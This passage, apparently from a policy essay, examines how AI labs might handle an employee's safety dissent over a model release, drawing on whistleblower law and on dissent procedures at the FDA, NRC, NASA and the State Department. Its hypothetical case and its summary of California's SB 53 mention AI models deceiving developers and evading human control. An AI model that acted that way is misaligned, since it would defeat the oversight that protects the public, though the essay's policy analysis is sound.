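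This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Hotline calls are also often about ordinary personnel problems, and the number of lawsuits would be a poor measure of whether a lab had judged a model's risks correctly. But the result is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that a company with many complaints must be in trouble.

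Internal reports of serious safety concerns can rise even when fewer employees have such concerns. In a hypothetical lab, 40 employees have a serious concern in the first year, but only one in ten trusts the internal reporting channel enough to use it, so the lab gets 4 reports. The lab then improves both its safety reviews and its complaints procedure. The next year only 30 employees have a serious concern, but half of them report it, so the lab gets 15 reports. An executive who looked only at the number of reports would wrongly conclude that the reforms had failed.

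More complaints could therefore mean that more staff think somebody will listen, and not that they find the lab's decisions less legitimate. They could also mean that the safety reviews have got worse, and a lab can't tell which from the count alone. It would need to ask staff anonymously whether they had a concern they didn't report, and why. It could also track how many people sign their reports, and how many outside complaints come from people who never tried the internal channel.

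AIWI wants companies to publish information such as how many reports they receive, what happens to them, how many people complain of retaliation, and how much staff trust the system. In July 2025, it found that none of the major AI companies published such figures. The first company to do so would risk headlines about its large number of safety complaints, so labs have a reason to publish together.

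A formal channel is not enough to win trust. Board Agenda describes research on people who had called a whistleblowing helpline. Reports through companies' speak-up channels led to more investigations, and the whistleblowers found these channels more effective at stopping wrongdoing. Yet in at least half of these cases, the whistleblower doubted that the investigation was serious. Callers mentioned retaliation in nearly 40% of all cases, though the rate among all whistleblowers is probably lower, because people whose reports went well have less reason to call a helpline. Still, a lab could investigate every concern and leave half the people who raised them unconvinced, especially if it never told them what the investigators had done.

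### When the danger is legal

Near and Miceli's definition covers immoral and illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones, but most whistleblower laws are narrower. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that in the United States, federal law generally protects private-sector staff only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. That works for accounting fraud, which is already illegal, but few laws forbid a company to release a model that its own safety researcher considers dangerous.

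Some laws protect employees who warn about dangers that break no law. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on proposals for California, gives several examples. Federal law protects railway workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith. Illinois protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public, and New York has a similar rule. Lawmakers therefore had models for an AI law that would protect warnings even when no law had been broken.

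The other difficulty is that the researcher may be disputing a judgement rather than reporting misconduct. A typical fraud case depends on a fact that someone hid, but here the committee may have read her results, hidden nothing, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. A law that protects anyone who "reasonably believes" there is a serious danger can still cover her, because two competent people can reasonably disagree about the same test results and a court needn't decide who was right. But the company could cite the committee's conclusion as evidence that her fear was unreasonable, and she would be arguing against colleagues with similar expertise. She might also struggle to show that the danger was specific, because hidden behaviour in a small share of runs could lead to many different harms or to none.

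Lawmakers could instead protect staff who report that a company broke its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold advised California not to require such a breach for protection, because companies could then reduce their exposure by promising less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report that followed, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI development more transparent. California passed its law, SB 53, a few months later.

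### The law in December 2026

The table covers the main laws and proposals for people who work at AI companies.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could use it | What they could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | California employees of frontier developers who assess or manage risk | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules |
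| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | All employees in California | A breach of any law, including SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, Article 87 | Due to apply from August 2026 | Workers whom the EU's whistleblower directive protects | A breach of the AI Act |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No sign that Congress has passed it | AI employees; contractors too in one version | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers even if legal |
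| New York City bill | No reported vote | People who report AI companies' violations | Violations that lead to a fine or penalty |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the law protects California employees responsible for assessing or managing risk when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers risks from help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, crimes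 such as murder or theft that an AI system commits autonomously, and AI systems that evade human control.

If the hypothetical researcher works in California, the law probably covers her, because she tests models for risk. Her finding also fits the category of evading control. The hard part would be connecting a small share of deceptive runs to 50 casualties. Her colleagues in product teams have no such protection for warnings about danger, and someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have had it either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics objected to late amendments narrowing whom the law protects. The restriction is odd, since an engineer who builds a model may discover a danger the safety team missed.

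Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give these risk staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, which is an easier test than the "reasonable cause" she needs for protection from retaliation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. These updates partly fill a gap in OpenAI's published policy, which sets no deadline for reviewing safety concerns. But in the invented case the committee approved the release two days after the hearing, so the first update could arrive weeks after the launch.

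California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, protects every employee in the state who reports a breach of any law to the government or to someone at the company who can correct it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. A lab that breaks its own safety promises may therefore also break the law, and any of its California employees can report that under section 1102.5. In 2025 AIWI had warned that staff who reported broken safety promises would have no legal protection unless the company chose to provide it. The change is an improvement, but it gives companies some incentive to promise less, a problem that worried Bullock and Arnold.

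SB 53 also requires companies to report some incidents to the state within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The duty doesn't cover deception in tests designed to elicit it. If the researcher's finding came from such a test, the company may not have to report it as an incident, and the state might hear about it only from her.

European law gives dissenters more choice about where to report. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen wrote that the extension would take effect in August for employees whose contracts come under EU law. The directive lets a worker go to a public authority without reporting to her employer first. If she reports internally, the company must acknowledge the report within seven days and give her feedback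 within three months. She may also go public in some cases, such as when the authorities don't act in time or she has good grounds to think there is an imminent danger to the public.

The directive still requires a breach, but this includes acts that defeat a law's purpose as well as acts that break its letter. The AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A release based on a careless assessment might therefore be a breach, so a European researcher could sometimes turn a disagreement about judgement into a legal complaint. Her case would be harder to make if the assessment was careful and she only disagreed with it.

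OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, but Meta didn't sign. Signatories agreed not to retaliate against anyone who uses information from their work to warn the authorities about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. This applies even if the company hasn't breached the AI Act. Signatories also agreed to let staff challenge risk decisions openly.

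The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues treated both as pending on 20 August. The Act's main advantage over SB 53 is that an employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger without showing that it might meet California's threshold for a catastrophe. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

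Federal law could also take protection away. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September. Both drafts would override state AI laws, and either could affect SB 53, depending on the final wording. Workers in California might then lose their existing narrow protection and get either a better one or none.

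New York officials have gone furthest in encouraging people to come forward. In September 2026 the state began soliciting complaints from employees of AI companies that may be breaking state law (Clark, 2026, *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*). That month the city council's speaker, Julie Menin, proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any fines or penalties recovered from AI companies after a report (Cattan, 2026, *NYC Lawmakers Propose Financial Rewards for AI Whistleblowers*). WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes the plan as a pilot. The council held a hearing on 5 October, and the bills were still pending when the US Chamber of Commerce filed its objections later that month. The Chamber argued that whistleblower bounties, private lawsuits and several kinds of penalty would together create substantial litigation risk (Tomkowitz, 2026, *Committee of the Whole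 Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*).

Rewards seem to bring out more information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41% of those in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% of those in other industries. But there are no penalties to share if nobody has broken a rule, so the New York City bill would do little for a researcher who objects to a lawful release, unless the council's other bills made the release unlawful.

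Staff also need to know which officials they can safely talk to. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that, before the hearing, Menin encouraged current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". SB 53 doesn't include city councils, journalists or outside evaluators such as METR in its list of recipients for warnings about danger. A California employee who accepted Menin's invitation might have been protected by the state's older law if she testified about a legal violation, but probably not if she only warned of a danger that broke no law.

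### Does an outside route weaken the internal one?

Executives could reasonably worry that staff who can call a government hotline, and perhaps earn a reward for it, will stop telling their managers about problems. The company would then lose the chance to fix those problems early. People on a release committee might also write less down if they expected their notes to reach the Attorney General, which would make it harder for a dissenter to learn why the committee decided against her.

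The SEC's experience is some evidence against the first worry, since most of the people it rewarded had reported internally first, even though they could earn money by going outside. Its rules encourage this. An employee who reports to her company and then goes to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of her internal report, and taking part in the company's own process can increase her award. New York City could copy both rules. An AI lab would probably need a shorter period, because it can release a model within days of a hearing.

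An outside route also gives managers a reason to take internal complaints seriously, much as Hirschman thought the possibility of leaving could make an organisation listen. If the committee knows that the researcher can call the Attorney General, a careless reply to her memo becomes riskier. She can also trust the internal process a little more, because if she doubts the company's claim that it has investigated, she can ask someone else to look. This argument is plausible, but the whistleblowing studies above don't test it directly. Comparing the number of internal reports at labs before and after SB 53 would help, if labs published those numbers.

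The effect would probably depend on how the company treats people who go outside. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes. They point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Staff who see a colleague lose her job after objecting internally may decide that this is riskier than going outside, because managers will know who raised an internal objection but may never learn who called an outside hotline.

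Employees who report outside the company also need to reach someone who can act. Bullock and Arnold thought that how a government handles a warning might matter even more than protection from retaliation. They recommended a secure office or hotline with procedures for receiving reports, sharing them and acting on them, and warned that without one there might be no clear chain of command. OpenAI's policy already points staff to the Attorney General's hotline. An ordinary investigator could check a report of a skipped test by asking for the records, but for the researcher's complaint, the office would need someone who could read her results and judge before launch day whether the committee had underestimated the danger.

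## How have regulators, space agencies and diplomats handled expert dissent?

Four American agencies have formal procedures for handling disputes between their own experts: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors; the space agency NASA; and the State Department. The best-documented dispute is over eteplirsen, a muscular dystrophy drug, because the FDA published most of the argument when it approved the drug in 2016.

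### The eteplirsen appeal

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. The muscles of boys with the disease contain almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and they die young. In 2016 the disease had no approved drug. The company Sarepta hoped eteplirsen would make about 13% of patients produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

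The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients do better on it. The drug must have an effect on another measure, such as a protein level, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". In Sarepta's best-controlled study, levels of the protein dystrophin in 12 patients rose by an average of roughly 0.3% of the normal level. Both sides agreed that the rise was real, but they disagreed about whether such a small rise was likely to help anyone.

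Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally have made the decision, thought it wasn't, and the review team agreed with him. Before these results were available, an outside advisory committee had also voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre and was two levels above Unger, decided to approve the drug anyway. She argued that regulators work hard to avoid approving useless drugs but give little thought to the opposite mistake of rejecting a drug that works, which harms patients.

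Unger appealed on 18 July (Unger, 2016, *Agency Scientific Dispute*). He could have asked for a panel of experts, but Woodcock would have appointed its chair and made the final decision herself, so they both agreed this would be pointless. The appeal went instead to a review board of mostly ombudsmen from across the agency. The board could judge only the procedure, namely whether Unger had been able to put his case and whether Woodcock had considered the evidence.

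Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist, chaired the board and reported its findings to the agency's commissioner, Robert Califf, in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). The board found that Unger had had an adequate hearing, as he himself had conceded, and that Woodcock knew the evidence against her position well. It therefore didn't recommend sending the decision back to her.

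But the board also found Woodcock's early involvement "troubling". She told the board that she had leaned towards approval as early as 2014 and had tried to persuade the reviewers. On 4 May 2016 she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, before she had seen even drafts of their written reviews. When she later circulated a draft of her reasons, only three people commented, and only one challenged her analysis. A reviewer who knew the scientific literature well told the board that parts of her argument were new, but that there seemed no point in answering it.

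Unger's hearing was therefore a poor guide to how freely his colleagues could speak. The board thought he had got it partly through "his own perseverance" and force of personality. A lab could likewise misjudge its process by looking at how it treats its most senior and stubborn critic. If the committee had already announced what it wanted, the researcher might still use her forty minutes well, while a junior colleague kept a relevant result to himself.

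Nobody independent had formally judged the science either. The board noted that Woodcock was the only person who had reviewed Unger's scientific objections and that she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". It urged Califf to review the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do so. Borio added that, in her own opinion, the data didn't support approval.

On 13 September, Califf sent his draft decision to both sides and gave them until the end of the next day to point out "significant factual errors", according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Unger replied that one analysis of muscle samples taken before treatment had found dystrophin in 13% of fibres and a second had found it in 1.1%, and that Woodcock hadn't known this when she signed her decision. He had told the board earlier, though, that his charts of these results probably wouldn't have changed her mind. Borio complained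 that the draft never mentioned the 0.3% figure. Califf's final memo did say the dispute was about whether the amount of dystrophin was enough, so the comments seem to have improved his explanation, but they didn't change the decision.

According to BioPharma Dive, Califf wrote that overruling a centre director would be right only if the available data could not support her decision. He also disagreed with the board about Woodcock's conduct, which he thought was normal for a hands-on manager. Her remark to the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", however, troubled him. She meant that without an approval the company would run out of money for research. He asked her about it and concluded that she had decided on the scientific evidence alone.

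That November Califf said his decision "ended up being procedural", because he didn't think a political appointee should make decisions about individual products (BioCentury, *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision*, 2016). This is a sensible reason for him not to judge the science, but it doesn't justify refusing the expert panel that the board had suggested. Unger had asked for a scientific review, but both of the reviews he got were of the procedure.

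The appeal didn't change Unger's mind. Pink Sheet's *FDA’s Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent* reports that he was still publicly unhappy about the approval the following June. Three years after the approval, he resisted a sister drug that relied on the same protein measure, and another official granted Sarepta's appeal against him, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. But Unger stayed at the agency, and he and Califf urged the correction or retraction of a misleading 2013 paper about eteplirsen. He seems to have accepted that the decision was the FDA's to make while still thinking it was wrong. The appeal may have helped him accept this, or he may have thought he could do more good by staying. The lead reviewer, Ronald Farkas, had quit, Lincoln Daily News reported.

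The scientific question is still open. In November 2025 BioPharma Dive (2025) reported that Sarepta had not yet clearly shown in follow-up tests that its Duchenne drugs help patients, and that two drugs related to eteplirsen had missed the main goal of a nine-year trial. Sarepta blames the pandemic for disrupting the trial. The FDA is now considering whether to give those two drugs full approval, with a target date of 28 February 2027, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Accepts sNDAs for Sarepta's AMONDYS 45 and VYONDYS 53* (2026). None of this proves that Unger was right about eteplirsen, but because the FDA published the arguments, anyone can compare each side's predictions with what happened. A lab that kept its dissenting memos could make the same comparison to learn whose judgement to trust.

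### Two routes at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate procedures for objections before and after a decision. An employee who helps to write or review a document can file a "non-concurrence" while the agency is still working on it. Once the agency has taken a position, staff who disagree can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel then examines the issue and reports to a senior manager, who decides and replies. An employee unhappy with the answer to a non-concurrence can then file a differing professional opinion, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains.

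*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to 10 days with one generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and its staff filed differing professional opinions against both extensions. Lochbaum, a longtime critic of the agency, used the subtitle *18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong* to characterise its response to the staff.

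Staff rarely use these procedures. They filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014 (NRC, 2014). The NRC was encouraged that only 15% of surveyed employees said they would be unwilling to file one. The real share is probably higher, as with other surveys about reporting, and the figure doesn't show whether the unwilling employees feared retaliation or expected to be ignored. The NRC bans retaliation "in any form", and under its rules a dissenter can still go to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel (which investigates retaliation against federal employees) or Congress.

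A 2000 audit by the NRC's inspector general found that staff didn't think the procedures resolved disagreements effectively. Offices ran them differently, decisions were late, and dissenters waited a long time to hear anything. The agency looked for improvements again in 2018, and in October 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an outside group, was still advising it to work faster.

The agency overhauled both procedures in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the old and new timetables, in business days:

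| Procedure | Before | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 days on average | 11 to 15 days |
| Differing professional opinion | Target of 135 days, which the agency often missed | 11 to 21 days |

Two trial cases, both non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 days. The agency saves time partly by letting the staff who handle a dissent work on nothing else. It also ranks each objection by safety importance and puts less effort into those that rank low. Mike King, its executive director for operations, said many of the disputes "are not all that safety significant" and that staff shouldn't spend years on them.

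Quick answers help dissenters a lot, but ranking objections by their importance for safety is riskier. Experts often disagree about how much something matters for safety, so whoever ranks an objection may be deciding most of the dispute before the review starts. The changes also respond to a law and an executive order intended to speed up the agency's work. If the managers who want a licence issued quickly also rank the objections, staff will have reason to distrust the ranking.

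### NASA before and after its accidents

On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* was due to launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. They recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and the company's executives then met privately and withdrew it. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the objection. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

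In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit *Columbia*'s wing during launch. Engineers wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the damage, but managers didn't pursue the request. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they could get the photographs they needed to find out. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven astronauts died.

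In both cases the engineers could speak, but only to people who were worried about the schedule and controlled what reached their superiors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the *Challenger* disaster. NASA's reforms after *Challenger* had either not gone deep enough or not lasted the 17 years between the two disasters. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system that investigators had criticised in 1986, but it found managers who were "clearly overconfident".

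NASA then created "technical authorities", senior specialists who can challenge the managers in charge of a mission's cost and schedule. It first set them up as a separate organisation but later moved them into its existing engineering departments. There are three kinds, for engineering, safety, and health, and they are responsible for guiding formal dissents through the system (NASA, 2023). An employee can take a formal dissent up the management chain as far as NASA's Administrator.

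NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an earlier guide, counted a disagreement as a dissent only if the person had a sound rationale, thought the issue important enough for higher management, and specifically asked for a recorded decision. Saying "I can live with it" did not count. The researcher's memo would probably qualify as a dissent.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch of the shuttle *Discovery*, because more foam might come loose. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their case and overruled them. They put their objections on record but didn't try to stop the launch, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* returned safely. This is a clear example of experts accepting a safety decision they had opposed. But they could accept it because, if the decision was wrong,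 NASA would probably have lost the shuttle but not its crew. An AI lab can't easily offer a similar safeguard to researchers who disagree with its decisions.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms made NASA safer. The agency's guide mentions many dissents that led to safer designs or decisions, but NASA is not a neutral judge of that. It lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 after *Columbia*. Even at the earlier rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

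Outside opinion was mixed. In 2003, before the new system existed, officials argued over whether it was safe to send a new crew to the space station. Harold Gehman, who had chaired the *Columbia* board, told Congress that "the system did not take care of this problem itself", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. He didn't want safety to depend on managers stepping in at the last moment once pressure over cost and schedule returned. Reviewers of the shuttle's return to flight later criticised NASA's leadership but said much of the workforce understood the problem. NASA was still checking in 2017 and 2018 whether its technical authorities did what the board had intended (NASA, 2018).

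### The Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to bypass their superiors and send objections about foreign policy to the department's leaders in Washington. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State, writes the reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The reply comes from outside the dissenter's embassy or bureau, but its writers work for the Secretary whose policy she is disputing.

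Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how often the State Department's Dissent Channel changes policy. The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, says that recent dissents have led to new policies and changed existing ones. But the messages are mostly secret, so outsiders can't check this. The effect of even a famous dissent can be hard to judge. In July 2021, the month before Kabul fell, about two dozen staff at the embassy there warned that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left. A day later, the United States announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had helped it, but officials had already been planning them.

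In the clearest recent case, dissent did not stop the US government from dismantling USAID, its foreign aid agency. State Department officers and USAID staff sent a message opposing the decision, but the government closed the agency in July 2025. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries, and ten of the signatories won an award for constructive dissent. One of the ten, Eric Burkett, said he was proud "to have stood against the tide", which suggests that some people value a dissent channel even when it doesn't change the decision, though that isn't the same as accepting the decision.

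The channel still exists, at least on paper, since State Department (2026) rules updated in January refer to it. Whether diplomats feel safe using it depends heavily on who is in charge. In 2017, when about a thousand of them signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, his spokesman said they should "either get with the program or they can go". In 2023 a spokesman for Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Blinken welcomed dissent (Government Executive, *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent*, 2023). More recently AlterNet, summarising a report by *Politico*, described "a pervasive sense of fear" at many posts and said that promotions depend partly on "fidelity" to the administration's goals. This evidence is second-hand and comes from unnamed officials, but written protections can't do much for dissenters under a promotion system like that.

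### What a lab could copy

The table compares three features that recur in these procedures.

| Agency | Written answer | Judge outside the chain of command | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (eteplirsen) | Yes, from the review board and the commissioner | For the procedure, but not the science | Published with the approval |
| NRC | Yes, after a panel reports | The panel advises, and a senior manager decides | Agency has published some case files |
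| NASA | Higher management gives a recorded decision | Technical authorities guide the dissent, but senior managers decide | Kept if the dissenter asks for it |
| State Department | Yes, from the Policy Planning Staff | Outside the dissenter's bureau, but not outside the department | Kept, but mostly secret |

At all four agencies, a senior official makes the final decision, much as executives do at AI labs, where staff may object. A dissent channel can therefore give dissenters more than the labs promise in writing while leaving the final decision to leaders.

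A written answer forces the decision-maker to address the actual objection. When Califf let the dissenters see his draft first, they caught an important omission in a day. A lab could likewise let the researcher review the committee's draft reasons before it announces a release.

An independent judge of the technical question is harder to provide, and the eteplirsen case shows what happens without one. The FDA's unused panel had a good rule that one member would usually come from a list provided by the dissenter. To be independent in that case, the panel would also have needed someone other than Woodcock to appoint its chair and act on its report. At a lab, the board could appoint a few people who hadn't worked on the model, including one from the dissenting researcher's list, and require the chief executive to answer their findings in writing before the launch.

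Agencies disagree about whether to publish records of dissent. The FDA released names and arguments, and the NRC's *DPO-2008-001* (2010) is a public file on a single dissent that includes the appeal papers. In 2023 the State Department resisted giving Congress the Kabul message because it feared that diplomats would stop writing candidly. A lab has the same worry, and it also has trade secrets and security to protect. It could keep a full private record for its board and outside evaluators, and publish a shorter one without names.

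The FDA and the NRC also have an independence that a lab can't give itself, because they judge products that other organizations make. Unlike a lab's executives, the officials on both sides of the eteplirsen dispute didn't stand to profit from the product, although Sarepta's finances still came up in their discussion. NASA is a closer match to a lab because it built and flew its own shuttles under schedule pressure, and its dissent procedures failed more disastrously than those of the other agencies.

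Public agencies also have a mandate from elected governments. An FDA reviewer who loses an argument can tell herself that Congress gave the agency this decision, and that Congress, the courts and the press can all examine how it was made. A lab's release committee has no such mandate. If the lab ignores its own dissent procedure, there may be no regulator to notice, except where laws like California's apply.

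Settled standards make a difference too. Unger and Woodcock disagreed bitterly about whether the evidence met a legal test, but both accepted the test, and at Palo Verde everyone could see that 62 days exceeded the 10-day standard. Robinson's hope that AI labs might run like nuclear plants or airports depends on standards of this kind, which labs mostly still write for themselves and can change. Standards can leave room for dispute, as when the FDA had never defined "reasonably likely", but they narrow it to a question a panel can answer. A panel that took up the researcher's memo might have no agreed limit on deception to apply.

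## Can a fair process oblige a dissenter when the outcome may be catastrophic?

Ellis Unger kept working at the FDA after it approved a drug he thought it should have rejected, and he seems to have accepted that the decision was the agency's to make. Psychology may explain why he accepted this, but it can't establish whether he should have. MacCoun quotes Tyler writing in 2003 that his own model of why people obey authorities "does not address normative issues", such as whether they ought to obey. Similarly, an employee with a strong moral conviction may reject a release however fair the process was, and that alone doesn't make her right or wrong.

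### Whether a fair procedure makes the result right

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished cases by whether a right answer exists independently of the procedure. If none exists, whatever result a fair procedure produces is fair, which Rawls called pure procedural justice. For example, when people gamble on fair terms and nobody cheats, nobody has a complaint about who ends up with the money. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a right answer, but no procedure is certain to find it. Rawls's example was a criminal trial, which should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but sometimes fails even when everyone follows the rules.

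A safety review is much more like the trial than the bet. In the invented case, the committee's vote has no effect on whether the model will hide dangerous behaviour from its supervisors once the public is using it.

Morss, a legal scholar, argues against Rawls that pure procedural justice better represents what we want from trials. Even if he is right, the argument doesn't carry over well to AI labs. A fair trial gives the defendant something the state owes her, whatever the verdict. But a lab's main duty to people outside it is not to hurt them, and giving an employee a fair hearing doesn't protect those people if the committee is wrong.

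Deciding whether to accept a known risk may be closer to pure procedural justice. Suppose everyone agreed that a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and would also speed up medical research by a year. There may be no correct answer about whether to accept that trade, so a fair procedure might be the only way to settle it. But the gamblers in Rawls's example chose to bet, whereas the public has not agreed to this risk. A procedure for accepting it on the public's behalf would have to be fair to the public, and so far only staff have had a hearing.

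### Reasons to defer

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that an authority's job is to serve the people under it. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains his two main conditions for legitimate authority. The "normal justification thesis" requires that people act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by following their own judgement. Under the "independence condition", getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Raz accepted that meeting both conditions is not always enough.

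The hypothetical researcher already has reasons to protect the public and to avoid keeping a useful product from it. If the committee judges risk better than she does, she will probably act on both reasons more successfully by following its decision. The independence condition is harder to assess. In Placani's example, a yacht club bans inflatable toys from its marina, and a member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by leaving the decision to the board. Whether to help release a model that might kill people looks more like a choice someone should make for herself. But if the researcher cares about those people, she should presumably care more about their safety than about who decided.

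If the committee has authority, the dissenter can't just weigh its decision alongside her other reasons and act on her overall judgement. Raz compared an authority to a judge, whose verdict replaces the arguments the parties made. The dissenter may still think the committee was wrong, but she shouldn't act on the reasons it has already weighed. This applies only within the committee's jurisdiction, and outside it the decision doesn't replace even trivial reasons.

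In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) starts with what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing what should be done gives someone the right to decide. His reply is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The researcher commits this fallacy if she thinks her test results entitle her to overrule the committee, and the committee commits it if it thinks its expertise entitles it to take risks with other people's lives.

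Estlund doesn't think fairness alone creates authority either. If it did, we could replace elections, or a lab's process for deciding releases, with coin flips, which are perfectly fair and cheaper. He uses the jury as his model. When a jury convicts someone after a proper trial, the jailer has a moral duty not to free the prisoner, even if the jailer is sure the prisoner is innocent. The verdict binds the jailer partly because trials tend to get the answer right. Trials don't have to be the most accurate method available, but they must do better than chance and better than any other method that people with reasonable views could all accept.

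If the researcher is a better judge of this model than the committee is, Raz's argument gives her no reason to obey. On Estlund's view, she might still have to obey, just as the jailer must respect the verdict even if he knows more than the jury.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason for restraint that depends less on how good the committee is. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one to do it. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking that a harmful act is a good idea, the chance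 that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose ten employees could each leak a document, and the leak would do more harm than good. If each has a 10% chance of misjudging this and acts on her own view, the chance of a leak is about 65%, even though nobody is selfish or especially careless. Vetoes create the same problem. If five reviewers each had a veto and each wrongly objected to 10% of safe models, independently of the others, the lab would hold back about 41% of its safe models.

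Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, or they can set a higher bar for acting alone. In one version of their model, where four people are able to act, each should do so only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. People can also "comply in action, defy in thought", by letting a vote or an existing institution decide while they go on disagreeing. Deferring in this way can also mean holding back. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers together, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following February.

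The unilateralist's curse also applies to the lab. Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. Similarly, if several companies could release an equally dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to release it first. Executives who cite the curse against a leaker should therefore ask how many other labs would have released the model after seeing the same test results.

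### How much five reviewers can prove

For both Raz and Estlund, whether the researcher should defer depends on how often the procedure gets the answer right. The numbers below are invented.

A dissenter thinks a release is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so the odds of safety are 1 to 1. Five independent reviewers, each right 70% of the time, all call it safe. Each reviewer had a 70% chance of calling it safe if it is safe and a 30% chance if it is unsafe, so each opinion multiplies the odds of safety by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Together, the five opinions multiply the odds by 2.33⁵, raising them to about 69 to 1 and leaving a 1.4% chance that the release is unsafe.

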